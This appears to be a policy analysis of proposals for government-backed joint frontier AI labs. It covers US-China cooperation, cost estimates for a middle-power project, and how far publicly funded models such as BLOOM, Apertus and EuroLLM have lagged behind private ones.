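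A joint lab that keeps advancing avoids this problem because it is harder for a secret programme to catch up with. But the lab has to stay ahead of the fastest secret programme that either country fears. Goldstein and Salib expect a joint lab to be more careful than two racing countries would be, yet it could slow down for safety only as much as its lead allowed. A ceiling lets everyone slow down, if the countries can detect cheating quickly and cheaply enough.

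### When one rival is ahead

Goldstein and Salib compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race. On this reasoning, the closer two countries are in the race, the more they gain from cooperating.

Equal rivals may have the most reason to cooperate, but in Gan's model they also have the least time to respond when one of them cheats. If two equal countries pause, a cheat moves ahead as soon as it makes any progress, so monitoring can deter cheating only if a lead has to reach a certain size before it becomes decisive. In Gan's example, the agreement never holds if a six-month lead is decisive, and it holds for about a year if a twelve-month lead is needed.

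In Gan's model, a truce between unequal rivals is less durable because it preserves the leader's advantage, so the follower gains less from it and is more tempted to cheat. In the main example, each country can expect half of the control at stake in an open race. If the leader could expect 55% and the follower 45%, the agreement would last about 11 months instead of 19, and with a 60–40 split it would last only three. In the footrace, by contrast, the leader has the weaker reason to stop, and today the leader is the United States.

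There seems to be no direct published reply to the OpenSeek proposal, but an objection to Plan A applies to it even more strongly. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would attract China by offering it access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a position near the frontier, and that these are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. OpenSeek would put China at the frontier immediately and also give it half of the inference compute.

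### What the 2026 talks covered

Even as rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification methods through the Joint Verification Experiment (Bucknall and Siddiqui, 2025). Building the most powerful technology together would go much further, and the American and Chinese governments have shown no public sign of planning it.

The US and China's 2026 talks have dealt with managing risks. In July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended a modest exchange of technical practices that excluded export controls and access to American models. In September, the two governments agreed to hold regular discussions and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to cover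 technological cooperation, and the article reports that President Trump does not want to share America's lead. It also reports that Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel there that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

OpenAI, one of the companies in Goldstein and Salib's example, has also suggested something much more limited than a merger. In May, its head of global affairs said the company would support a US-led global governance body with China as a member, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

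Before the leaders met again, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). China's official summary of the 19 November meeting in Shenzhen promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Just before the summit, the United States had tightened restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China, and OpenSeek's owners would have to share that hardware.

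## What would it cost to reach the frontier and stay there?

Estimates of what a group of governments would have to spend on a frontier lab range from about €30 billion to $500 billion. The estimates were made in different years and cover different things, so they conflict less than they seem to.

### Three estimates

The lowest figure comes from *CERN for AI: The EU's seat at the table* (Centre for Future Generations, 2024), which budgeted €31.5 billion over three years for a European lab with 3,000 staff and 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two B200 AI chips. The superchips were the largest item, at €65,000 each. The lab was meant to match the leading companies' infrastructure by 2026. The Centre's op-ed *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* described the result as "a world-class AI developer" and put the price at €30–35 billion, a third of Horizon Europe,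 the EU's seven-year research fund.

The 2024 budget is mostly consistent with its own assumptions. Networking should cost slightly more than the published figure and electricity slightly less, but the differences roughly cancel out. The total looks dated, however. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) repeated the €30–35 billion unchanged a week after OpenAI and its partners had announced $100 billion for American data centres.

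Abecassis and colleagues don't price an institution at all. They project what a single leading training run and a single leading computing cluster will cost in 2028 if past growth continues. For the run, they start from the estimated cost of xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 and multiply it by 2.4 a year. For the cluster, they start from the hardware behind Grok 3 and multiply by 1.9:

training run: $480 million × 2.4³ ≈ $6.6 billion

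cluster: $3 billion × 1.9³ ≈ $20.6 billion

Adding the training and cluster figures would count some hardware twice, because the cost of a training run already includes a share of the cost of the machines it uses. The training figure leaves out researchers' pay, and the cluster figure covers chips, servers and networking. The blueprint also warns that neither figure is an annual budget, since a leading lab may undertake several such projects a year.

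Other forecasts in the blueprint are much higher. Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, while the blueprint's trend gives $1.15 billion for that year. So far the lower number looks closer. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates, and in July 2026 the most expensive run on the chart was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. However, the chart can't include runs whose cost nobody outside the company has been able to estimate.

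The highest estimate is about $500 billion over four years for a middle-power frontier project, from Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026), written within days of the Fable 5 suspension. Leicht assumes that the project needs roughly the compute that one major American lab has already scheduled, which he takes to be 3 million chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. They would draw 5–6 gigawatts. The project would have few customers at first, so it would need less compute for running models than an American lab, but perhaps more for research.

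### Where the $500 billion goes

The table sets Leicht's budget beside the 2024 European one, in billions of dollars, with euros converted at $1.15.

| Item | European lab (2024 estimate, three years) | Middle-power project (2026 estimate, four years) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, networking and data centres | 28 | 275–300 |
| Staff | 5 | 65 |
| Electricity and grid | 2 | 13 |
| Other operations | 1 | none listed |
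| Interim compute | none listed | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | none listed | 25 |
| Foreign coding agents | none listed | 3 |
| Political compensation | none listed | 80 |
| **Total** | **36** | **486–511** |

The parts therefore reach the total. For interim compute, the project would rent chips and take over government supercomputers until the new data centres open. It would also buy the useful half of the middle powers' AI sector, including companies such as Mistral and Cohere. Political compensation would go to people who might otherwise turn against the project: cheaper electricity for industry, money for regions that host data centres, and dividends for those harmed by its progress. Leicht calls this "effectively a package of bribes".

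Some of the smaller sums are less reliable. For staff, Leicht budgets $2.5 billion for about seven founders, $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, $40 billion for some 3,000 technical staff, and $10 billion to compensate recruits for the shares they would forfeit by leaving their current employers. These add up to $62.5 billion, close to his total of $65 billion. But paying 150 senior researchers his stated $5–8 million a year would cost $3–4.8 billion over four years, less than half the $10 billion he budgets. His figure for technical staff comes to $3.3 million per person per year, nearly six times the average in the European budget.

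Leicht's estimate of $3 billion for electricity looks too low. The other $10 billion in that row is for power plants and the grid. At the European budget's price of €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, $3 billion would power 5.5 gigawatts of data centres for about nine months. The data centres would use less electricity at first because they would open in stages, but a four-year project would probably still need several billion dollars more.

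None of this changes the order of magnitude, which is all Leicht claims to have right. He calls the total an "informed guess", says he is no expert on chips and data centres, and warns that his compute numbers "might be off by a lot". He also presents the staff breakdown as speculation. The $80 billion for political compensation has the least support, because he lists what it would buy but doesn't calculate the cost of any item.

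### Why the figures differ more than tenfold

Most of the difference between the two budgets comes from the number of chips. Leicht's project would have 3 million, 7.5 times as many as the European lab's 400,000. Including networking and buildings, the European budget comes to about $70,000 a chip and Leicht's to $92,000–100,000, or about 30–40% more. He expects a latecomer to pay more because it would have to hire expensive construction expertise and buy in a market where others have already claimed much of the supply. Leicht's budget also includes $133 billion for four items that the European budget doesn't list.

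The quantity grew partly because the estimates were made two years apart. In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations compared its proposed lab with the campuses of 100,000 superchips that OpenAI and xAI were due to have by 2025, so 200,000 was ambitious. By June 2026, Leicht was using a single company's plans for millions of chips as the comparison.

The blueprint's $6.6 billion is so much smaller because it covers only one training run. Leicht dismisses the low training costs of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's R1 for the same reason. Even if the final run cost only a few million dollars, he argues, a lab needs far more compute for the experiments that precede it, for the much heavier training that has become normal since 2025, and for the coding agents that do much of its research. A government that paid only for the training run would be unable to develop its next model.

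Leicht expects that, if all goes well, the project will have a rudimentary model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first clusters opening, and a frontier model about two years after launch. He adds that having a frontier model "helps for about three months". After that, the project needs a better one to stay at the frontier.

Private labs can partly fund their next model with revenue from the last one. According to Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture*, Anthropic told investors in May 2026 to expect second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of about $559 million. A joint project would start with government contracts and high-security customers, and Leicht expects it to need subsidies for the foreseeable future. If the blueprint's growth rate held after 2028, a leading cluster would cost about $74 billion by 2030. Neither institutional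 budget extends beyond its first three or four years, so both are better read as the cost of reaching the frontier.

The price also depends on when governments start. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki warned in 2024 that catching up would become more expensive the longer the EU waited. Leicht estimated in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion, because chips would be scarcer, the American labs would be further ahead, and the US government would be more alert to the threat. He said the project might need $1 trillion by the time ministers had agreed on $600 billion. The $100 billion is another guess, but if it is even roughly right, each month of negotiation would add about $17 billion, nearly half the total budget proposed for a European project in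 2024.

### What private companies spend

According to Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance*, American technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025, largely on AI infrastructure. Brookings cites a projection that five of them (Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Oracle) will together make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026. Leicht's project would spend an average of $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of the 2026 figure. The European lab's $12 billion a year would be under 2% of it.

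Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers can match such sums dollar for dollar. But to reach parity, a joint project would only have to match what one leading lab spends on research and training. The $700 billion is the spending of five companies, much of it on data centres that serve other businesses and billions of users.

Even by that standard, the 2024 budget now looks small. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent xAI's Colossus cluster. That rent alone would use up the European lab's three-year budget in 29 months.

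Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the larger sum, $500 billion, "isn't actually that much money" for Europe, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea together, though he also said that probably no treasury in the world would happily pay its share. Governments might recover some of the money. They would own the lab, taking on the early risk as they once did with Airbus, and could later sell shares in it. The Centre for Future Generations says a failed project could rent out its chips. But chips bought in 2027 will be worth less once newer ones are on sale, and a lab that never reaches the frontier may find few buyers for its shares.

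### What money may not buy

A rich coalition could still fail to get enough chips. Chip factories are already producing at full capacity, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, an analysis that accompanies a scenario of European decline. More chips for Europe would therefore mean fewer for someone else, mostly the United States. The forecast projects that Europe's AI data centres will reach a combined 2.3 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Leicht's project alone would need more than twice that.

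Nvidia would also need the US government's permission to export the chips. Leicht doubts that a government willing to restrict Fable 5 would let Nvidia equip a foreign project to build its equivalent. He argues that American sales to China are a poor guide because they are meant to keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, whereas Europe would have no advanced chips of its own even if the Americans refused to sell. The project's best hope would be Nvidia, which wants many customers and has more influence with the administration than Anthropic does. American officials might also allow the exports if they expected the project to fail.

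Expertise is easier to buy, though perhaps not for long. Leicht wants most of the technical staff to come from leading labs because they would bring unpublished methods with them. He calls this "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". Labs are increasingly keeping their internal teams separate, so each new recruit will know less of a lab's methods. If a joint project took three years to agree on salaries, the people it could afford might no longer know the methods it needed.

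The project would also need coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. The best are American, and without them even an excellent team would work more slowly than its rivals. Leicht budgets $3 billion to buy access for the first 18 months, by which time the project should have its own agents. But the sellers would be the companies it was trying to catch. He says that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier AI, and he hopes that OpenAI might be more willing to allow it. He told 80,000 Hours that the project could fall back on Chinese open-source agents, though it would then start more slowly.

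### Semiconductors as a shield

Leicht proposes that the coalition of middle powers threaten to restrict its own supplies to the chip industry if Washington stops chip sales to the project. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory, and Japan makes other chipmaking equipment.

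Leicht thinks this threat could work better than earlier European talk of using ASML as leverage, because the whole coalition would back it and because it would frighten Nvidia, which could then lobby Washington for the project. The demand would also be small, since the Americans would only have to keep selling chips. He reasons that a US government confident of its lead would rather tolerate a European project than endanger its own supply.

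That reasoning holds only while the project looks weak. As it approached the frontier, American intelligence agencies would have more reason to stop it, and an embargo would start to look worth its drawbacks. Leicht hopes that by then most of the chips would already be in the coalition's data centres, but the project would still need new chips to stay at the frontier.

Membership is also a problem. Leicht doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. A coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia would have ASML but neither Korean memory nor Japanese equipment. The United States could also retaliate outside AI, through tariffs, intelligence sharing or support for Ukraine. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that no clever AI policy solves this. To stop members from giving in one by one, he would have them irreversibly commit most of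 their money, staff and infrastructure.

In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, the blogger guywj argues that ASML has so far given Europe almost no leverage and has instead attracted American pressure. The fictional scenario *Europe 2031* imagines this continuing. In 2028, Washington forces the Dutch to cut ASML's exports to China, other European states offer little help, and Europe gets nothing in return. Such a lack of solidarity would make the shield fail.

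If the shield did fail, the middle powers would have used up their best bargaining asset. guywj would therefore use it first for a cheaper plan, in which the same coalition pools its supply-chain positions to bargain for guaranteed access to American frontier models and builds its own only if that fails. Both plans could collapse if the United States picked off members one at a time, but the bargaining plan would collapse before anyone had spent $500 billion. Bargaining first seems better, although on Leicht's figures a year of failed bargaining would add at least $200 billion to the cost of the lab.

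### Could new methods cut the bill?

These budgets are based on frontier AI continuing to need enormous numbers of chips. Some advocates of a joint project hope to avoid competing on those terms. The Centre for Future Generations advised the EU not to try to beat American companies at their own approach, because those companies have more experience, better infrastructure and years of unpublished results. It proposed three to ten research programmes on neglected ideas, such as combining neural networks with formal reasoning, designing systems whose safety can be proved mathematically, and tracing what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Abecassis and colleagues likewise think that further progress may require new algorithms, and that a joint project could concentrate on finding them.

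DeepSeek's success with fewer resources encouraged Petropoulos and colleagues. The field was moving towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and they thought this gave newcomers a chance to compete. In their view, money still mattered, but the best-funded developer wouldn't automatically win.

Leicht calls such bets long shots because a frontier company with more compute and talent will probably find any better method first. *Europe 2031* argues that more chips let researchers run more experiments, which makes efficient shortcuts easier to discover. Neither source offers data for this, but the history of reasoning models fits it. DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, a few months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, showing that a poorer lab could quickly reproduce a new method that another lab had found first.

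The best argument for the other side comes from the Centre for Future Generations, which says that private companies mostly copy one another and avoid research that might not be profitable, so a public lab could discover something they had all neglected. But the lab would have to keep the discovery secret. Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs, as Leicht's own recruitment plan assumes, and a company with several times as many chips could soon get more use out of the idea than the lab that discovered it.

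A new method might not save much money either. The Centre for Future Generations expects any promising approach to need a lot of compute before it becomes competitive, and pursuing several approaches in parallel takes more compute than pursuing one. That is why a budget for neglected ideas includes 400,000 chips. In the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), experts described compute and energy as Europe's most urgent priorities for the next two years. Some also wanted selective bets on alternative approaches, in addition to that investment.

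Distributed training lets data centres in different places work on one model. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* finds that this helps Europe somewhat, since few European sites have enough power for a frontier cluster and governments disagree about where to put one. Members could host several smaller centres instead, but they would still have to buy the chips.

The surest way to spend less is to build less capable systems. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, notes that AI applications below the frontier need far less computing capacity and investment, and can still raise productivity if many industries adopt them. Governments that choose this course give up parity with the frontier labs and continue to depend on others for the most capable systems. Leicht thinks a cheaper lab of this kind would not make up for losing access to the best American models.

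## How far behind have public and multinational models been?

Public money has already paid for several large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text. None had a budget close to those proposed for a joint frontier lab, and the main ones came out roughly two to three years after private models with similar test scores. That lag is a failure only for a project meant to match the best private models, and most of these were meant to be open, to respect copyright or to serve neglected languages.

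### BLOOM

The language model BLOOM came out in July 2022 with 176 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. BigScience, a collaboration that the company Hugging Face started with French researchers, built it on the Jean Zay supercomputer with a French public grant of computing time. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered for the project, and hundreds contributed directly. The model covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

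In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) aimed to release a multilingual model that performed about as well as other recent systems, and to document how a large collaboration could build one. They achieved the second aim. On the first, BLOOM roughly matched the original GPT-3 in English, but OpenAI had announced GPT-3, which had almost the same number of parameters, two years earlier. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, BLOOM solved 15.5% at the first attempt. A year earlier, OpenAI's Codex, a far smaller model that specialised in code, had solved 28.8%.

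BLOOM was still useful to researchers, who could download and inspect it. Before BigScience, the only non-corporate developer of large language models outside China was EleutherAI.

### Apertus, EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM

Three later European projects put other goals ahead of performance. One is Apertus, released in September 2025 by two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained its larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using up to 4,096 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

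In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) aimed to respect the owners of their training text and to represent more languages. They excluded text from websites that had opted out of AI crawlers, even text copied before the opt-out. The training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is in languages other than English.

EuroLLM-22B followed in December 2025, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *EuroLLM*. It covers the 24 official EU languages and 11 others. EU research programmes and Portugal's recovery plan supported the work, and EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing organisation, provided the compute. The model has 22.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens of text, according to the technical report, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026). The team removed step-by-step reasoning from the examples it used to teach the model how to answer, so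 the model came out without reasoning fifteen months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

OpenEuroLLM has similar goals but a larger consortium, with 20 partners and a budget of €37.4 million, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. The EU's Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM* lists transparency, compliance with the EU's AI Act and coverage of all official languages among its aims. By March 2026, the project had trained only research models with 2 billion parameters, and it planned an 8-billion-parameter model "by next summer" and a larger one afterwards, according to its *First year progress and next steps* (2026). The research models are meant to guide later training, so comparing them with a private company's best model would mean little.

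### Dating the lag

The EuroLLM team tested its model and several others on the same questions and used the same AI models to grade the answers. The table shows some of the results. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. FLORES measures translation, and the scores here cover only official EU languages.

| Model | Developer | Release | MMLU | HumanEval | FLORES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
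| Apertus-70B | Swiss public institutions | September 2025 | 67.9 | 44.5 | 85.1 |
| EuroLLM-22B | EU-funded consortium | December 2025 | 69.8 | 53.9 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | July 2024 | 68.3 | 59.3 | 83.6 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | Mistral | June 2025 | 77.3 | 73.6 | 86.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Allen Institute for AI | December 2025 | 80.1 | 87.6 | 80.1 |

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B performs about as well as EuroLLM-22B in English, and it beat Apertus-70B on eight of ten English tests with about a ninth of the parameters. By this comparison, Apertus was at least 14 months behind Meta, and EuroLLM about 17. But Llama 3.1 8B was a small model far from the frontier, so their lag behind the frontier must be longer.

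The first widely available private model with a similar MMLU score was GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT in November 2022 and scored 70.0% according to OpenAI. On that basis, Apertus was 33 months behind and EuroLLM-22B about 36. Both models did much better than GPT-3.5 on school mathematics problems, where GPT-4, from March 2023, is a closer match, so a comparison based on those problems would give a shorter gap. Counting unreleased models would make the gap longer, because Google's had reached similar MMLU scores by spring 2022 (67.5% for DeepMind's Chinchilla and 69.3% for PaLM).

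| Model | Private model used for the main estimate | Estimated lag | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | GPT-3 (2020) | about 25 months | at least 12 months, judging by Codex |
| Apertus-70B | GPT-3.5 (2022) | 33 months | 30 to 41 months |
| EuroLLM-22B | GPT-3.5 (2022) | 36 months | 33 to 44 months |

These estimates are rough. The companies gave their models worked examples and scored the answers differently from the EuroLLM team, which could shift a score by several points and the estimated lag by months. Some tests are also too hard to measure the lag. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four possible answers each, EuroLLM-22B scored 26.8% and Apertus-70B 21.4%, about what guessing would achieve. These results show only that neither model had reached the level where scores begin to rise.

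The Swiss team has since narrowed one gap. Apertus 1.5, released on 24 July 2026, can reason, handle longer texts and take inputs other than text, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). OpenAI had introduced reasoning 22 months earlier. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* compares the model with open models of the same size, which is a much easier standard than frontier models.

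### Success by other standards

EuroLLM-22B compares much better with other models on translation than on MMLU. On FLORES, no model in the comparison beat it, not even much stronger general models from Mistral and China's Qwen. Google's Gemma 3 27B was only a tenth of a point behind. The comparison left out closed models such as GPT-5, and the developers chose the tests, but the result suggests that a public project can keep up on a narrow task while years behind in general ability.

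Apertus has also had some success. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports more than four million downloads and some real-world uses, though weaknesses on key tasks still make the model less competitive. One user is Current AI, which is raising $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to proprietary AI. It built a prototype on Apertus in seven weeks, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. The downloads show interest in an open model, but not that people preferred it to a stronger one for the same job.

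Openness doesn't seem to cause the lag. The American non-profit behind OLMo also publishes its training data, and its model scored 80.1% on MMLU with less than half of Apertus-70B's parameters. However, OLMo translated European languages much worse. Some of the Swiss and EU models' lag may come from covering so many languages and, for Apertus, from leaving out text whose owners objected.

### Mistral as a comparison

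A private developer from a middle power has done better than EuroLLM. Mistral, the French company that Leicht suggested as a shared fast follower, released a 24-billion-parameter model six months before EuroLLM-22B, which is almost the same size. Mistral's model scored 67.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with EuroLLM's 50.8%. It also scored 47.5% on GPQA, well above guessing. So being European or small can't explain all of the public models' lag.

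Mistral's small model still trailed GPT-4 on MMLU, scoring 77.3% against the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported more than two years earlier, although it did better than GPT-4 at programming. Small models are designed to be cheap to run, so this gap is weak evidence of how far behind Mistral's largest models are. OECD's *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* claims that Mistral and DeepSeek have come close to leading models while spending less. That is encouraging for a joint project with a limited budget, but each of these companies has a single management, and a consortium of twenty partners may not work as quickly.

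### Projects that now aim for the frontier

The European Commission has become more ambitious. It announced a Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025 and launched it in Berlin the following month, according to its *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*. France and Germany are partners, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* called it the world's best-funded non-profit AI initiative. So far the initiative has mostly coordinated separate programmes, including a pilot that funds basic research and the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to train one very large model.

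The competition's stated goal was a European model that could outperform the world's best current systems, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced in June that the winner was EUROPA, a group led by the Italian company Domyn. The group will build an open model that has more than 400 billion parameters and works in all 24 official EU languages. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, said it would show "that we can match the best". A three-year lag would therefore count as a failure for EUROPA, but not for Apertus.

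Germany's innovation agency SPRIND is backing several companies instead. Its €125 million competition, which began in July 2026, is meant to produce three European frontier labs that will then need much larger investments.

Project Tapestry is the most international of the current efforts. It belongs to the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations. The Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, from a May 2026 meeting in Paris, claims there is "no meaningful sovereignty without frontier performance", because people won't adopt a national model that is much weaker than a foreign one.

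Under Tapestry's plan, every partner starts with the same base model, trains its copy on its own data, and returns the parameter changes but not the data. The consortium reviews and merges these changes, sends out the improved base, and the cycle repeats. Each partner can also keep its own version, which nobody could later withdraw.

The first test, finished on 1 September 2026, linked four sites in India, Australia and the United States. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reports that the method worked but had two problems that matter for speed. Halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse, so partners have to exchange updates often. The Indian site also had better hardware than the Australian one and finished processing its data first, so it merged only a couple of its partner's updates. A joint project whose members own very different computers could therefore rely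 on its strongest member.

That member might be India's BharatGen. According to Analytics India Magazine, it has secured close to ten billion rupees and 13,640 Nvidia H100 GPUs, more than three times the maximum used for Apertus. It plans a model with a trillion parameters, but the text model that India's Department of Science and Technology describes has 2.9 billion. Tapestry planned a small base model by the end of 2026 and a frontier-scale effort from summer 2027 at the earliest, if it can find the compute, data and money.

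Two other efforts are further from building a frontier model. The Trillion Parameter Consortium brings together supercomputing centres and laboratories from around the world, including American ones, to develop and use very large models for science and engineering. The OECD article presents it as the kind of cooperation that could eventually support frontier development. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) proposes a public-private lab for countries outside the United States and China, but its backers were still designing the first steps when they published the plan.

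### How much do small budgets explain?

Public and multinational projects have had very little compute by frontier standards. OpenEuroLLM's whole budget, about $43 million, is less than a tenth of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. The project won over 10 million GPU hours on four supercomputers (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). The 400,000-chip European lab proposed in 2024 could have supplied that much compute in about 25 hours. OpenEuroLLM's coordinator, Jan Hajič, said in March 2026 that finding more compute for the final models remained a significant challenge.

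But more compute would not have fixed everything. Apertus-70B used about twelve times as much training compute as EuroLLM-22B, assuming compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, yet EuroLLM-22B scored higher on eight of the ten English tests. Much of its advantage came from the last stage of training, when developers show a model examples of good answers. With better examples, EuroLLM's HumanEval score rose from 43.1% to 53.9%, although the underlying model was similar. The team used DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models to write many of those examples, so the project improved partly by relying on models from foreign labs, even though it wanted independence from them.

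A fully funded joint lab could therefore do much better than these projects, especially if it hired people who knew how to use the compute. How much better is unknown, and EUROPA might not settle the question. The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model* puts EUROPA's compute at no more than 2.5% of EuroHPC's total capacity for one year. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 GPUs. Even if EuroHPC had four times that many, EUROPA's share would be 2,400, fewer than the Swiss used for Apertus. Such limited compute would be enough to explain a model that fell far short of the frontier, though a model that came close would give governments much better evidence that a joint project can keep up.

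## Can a joint project stay a fixed distance behind?

A joint project could try to be a fast follower that stays a steady few months behind the frontier. If that worked, its members would get a much better model than public projects have produced so far, and it would cost less than matching the frontier. But the project would have to learn from the leading labs as fast as they advance, and those labs partly control how much it can learn.

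### Why following is cheaper than leading

A leading lab pays for failed experiments, many of which a follower can skip. OpenAI published few details of how it trained its first reasoning models in 2024, but once it started selling them, every other lab knew that the approach worked.

A follower can also use work that other labs have already done. Chinese labs publish many of their methods and model weights, so a joint project could download a strong model and train it further. Leicht proposes hiring researchers from leading labs for their knowledge of unpublished methods, but he gives no figures for how much time that would save.

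Distillation transfers a model's behaviour more directly. The follower gives a stronger model many tasks, collects its answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Sequoia Capital, an American venture capital firm, says this turns expensive discovery into a cheaper learning problem. It thinks distillation shortens the costly last stretch between a strong base model and a near-frontier system, and accounts for a meaningful share of the Chinese labs' advantage over American open models. Sequoia also credits the labs' researchers and compute. This is an investor's opinion that people outside the labs can't easily check.

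Chatham House suggests that middle powers explore distillation in partnership with companies such as Google DeepMind or DeepSeek. Without a partner, a joint project would have fewer options than a private Chinese lab. American labs generally forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, and a lab owned by governments could not easily ignore that rule. The project could distil from open-weight models, as the EuroLLM team did, but those models trail the closed ones.

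### How fast the compute bill falls

Waiting also saves money because better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Estimates of how fast this algorithmic efficiency improves differ widely.

The standard estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and training data:

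L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited N and D, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then treated each year's better methods as if they had made the model and its data larger:

effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

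Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a fixed error falls by a factor of e^(a + b) each year, or about three for models from 2012 to 2023. This estimate covers only pre-training, when a model first learns from a large body of text.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this result with two similar estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold from open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

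MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets a much higher figure, 16 to 60 times a year. It fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that used the least training compute for their capability. Its figure includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to answer well and to reason. It also measures how little training compute a latecomer needs to match an existing result, which is closer to a follower's position. The figure probably overstates algorithmic progress, because developers often tune newer models to the benchmarks and newer models often use more compute when they answer.

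Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds almost all the evidence suggests that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, although changing some assumptions could move certain estimates almost tenfold. It adds that most of the gain may come from better data. If so, a joint project that read every published paper would still miss much of the saving unless it could also get the data.

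The table shows what four rates would mean for a follower that wants to match one particular model. Six times a year is in the middle of Epoch's range.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after 4 months | Compute needed after 1 year | Wait until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 69% | 33% | 25 months |
| 6 times | 55% | 17% | 15 months |
| 16 times | 40% | 6% | 10 months |
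| 60 times | 26% | 2% | 7 months |

Having a tenth of a leading lab's compute is a realistic handicap. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Zhipu, now called Z.ai, makes some of the best open-weight models, and they trail the frontier by months. This is partly because Anthropic uses much of its compute to serve customers. But a threefold annual fall in the compute needed for a given capability still seems too slow to explain how close such companies are. In Epoch AI's data, a DeepSeek model from May 2025 has almost the same index score as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, with about an eighth of the estimated training compute. At the threefold rate, the compute needed would have fallen by only a quarter in three months.

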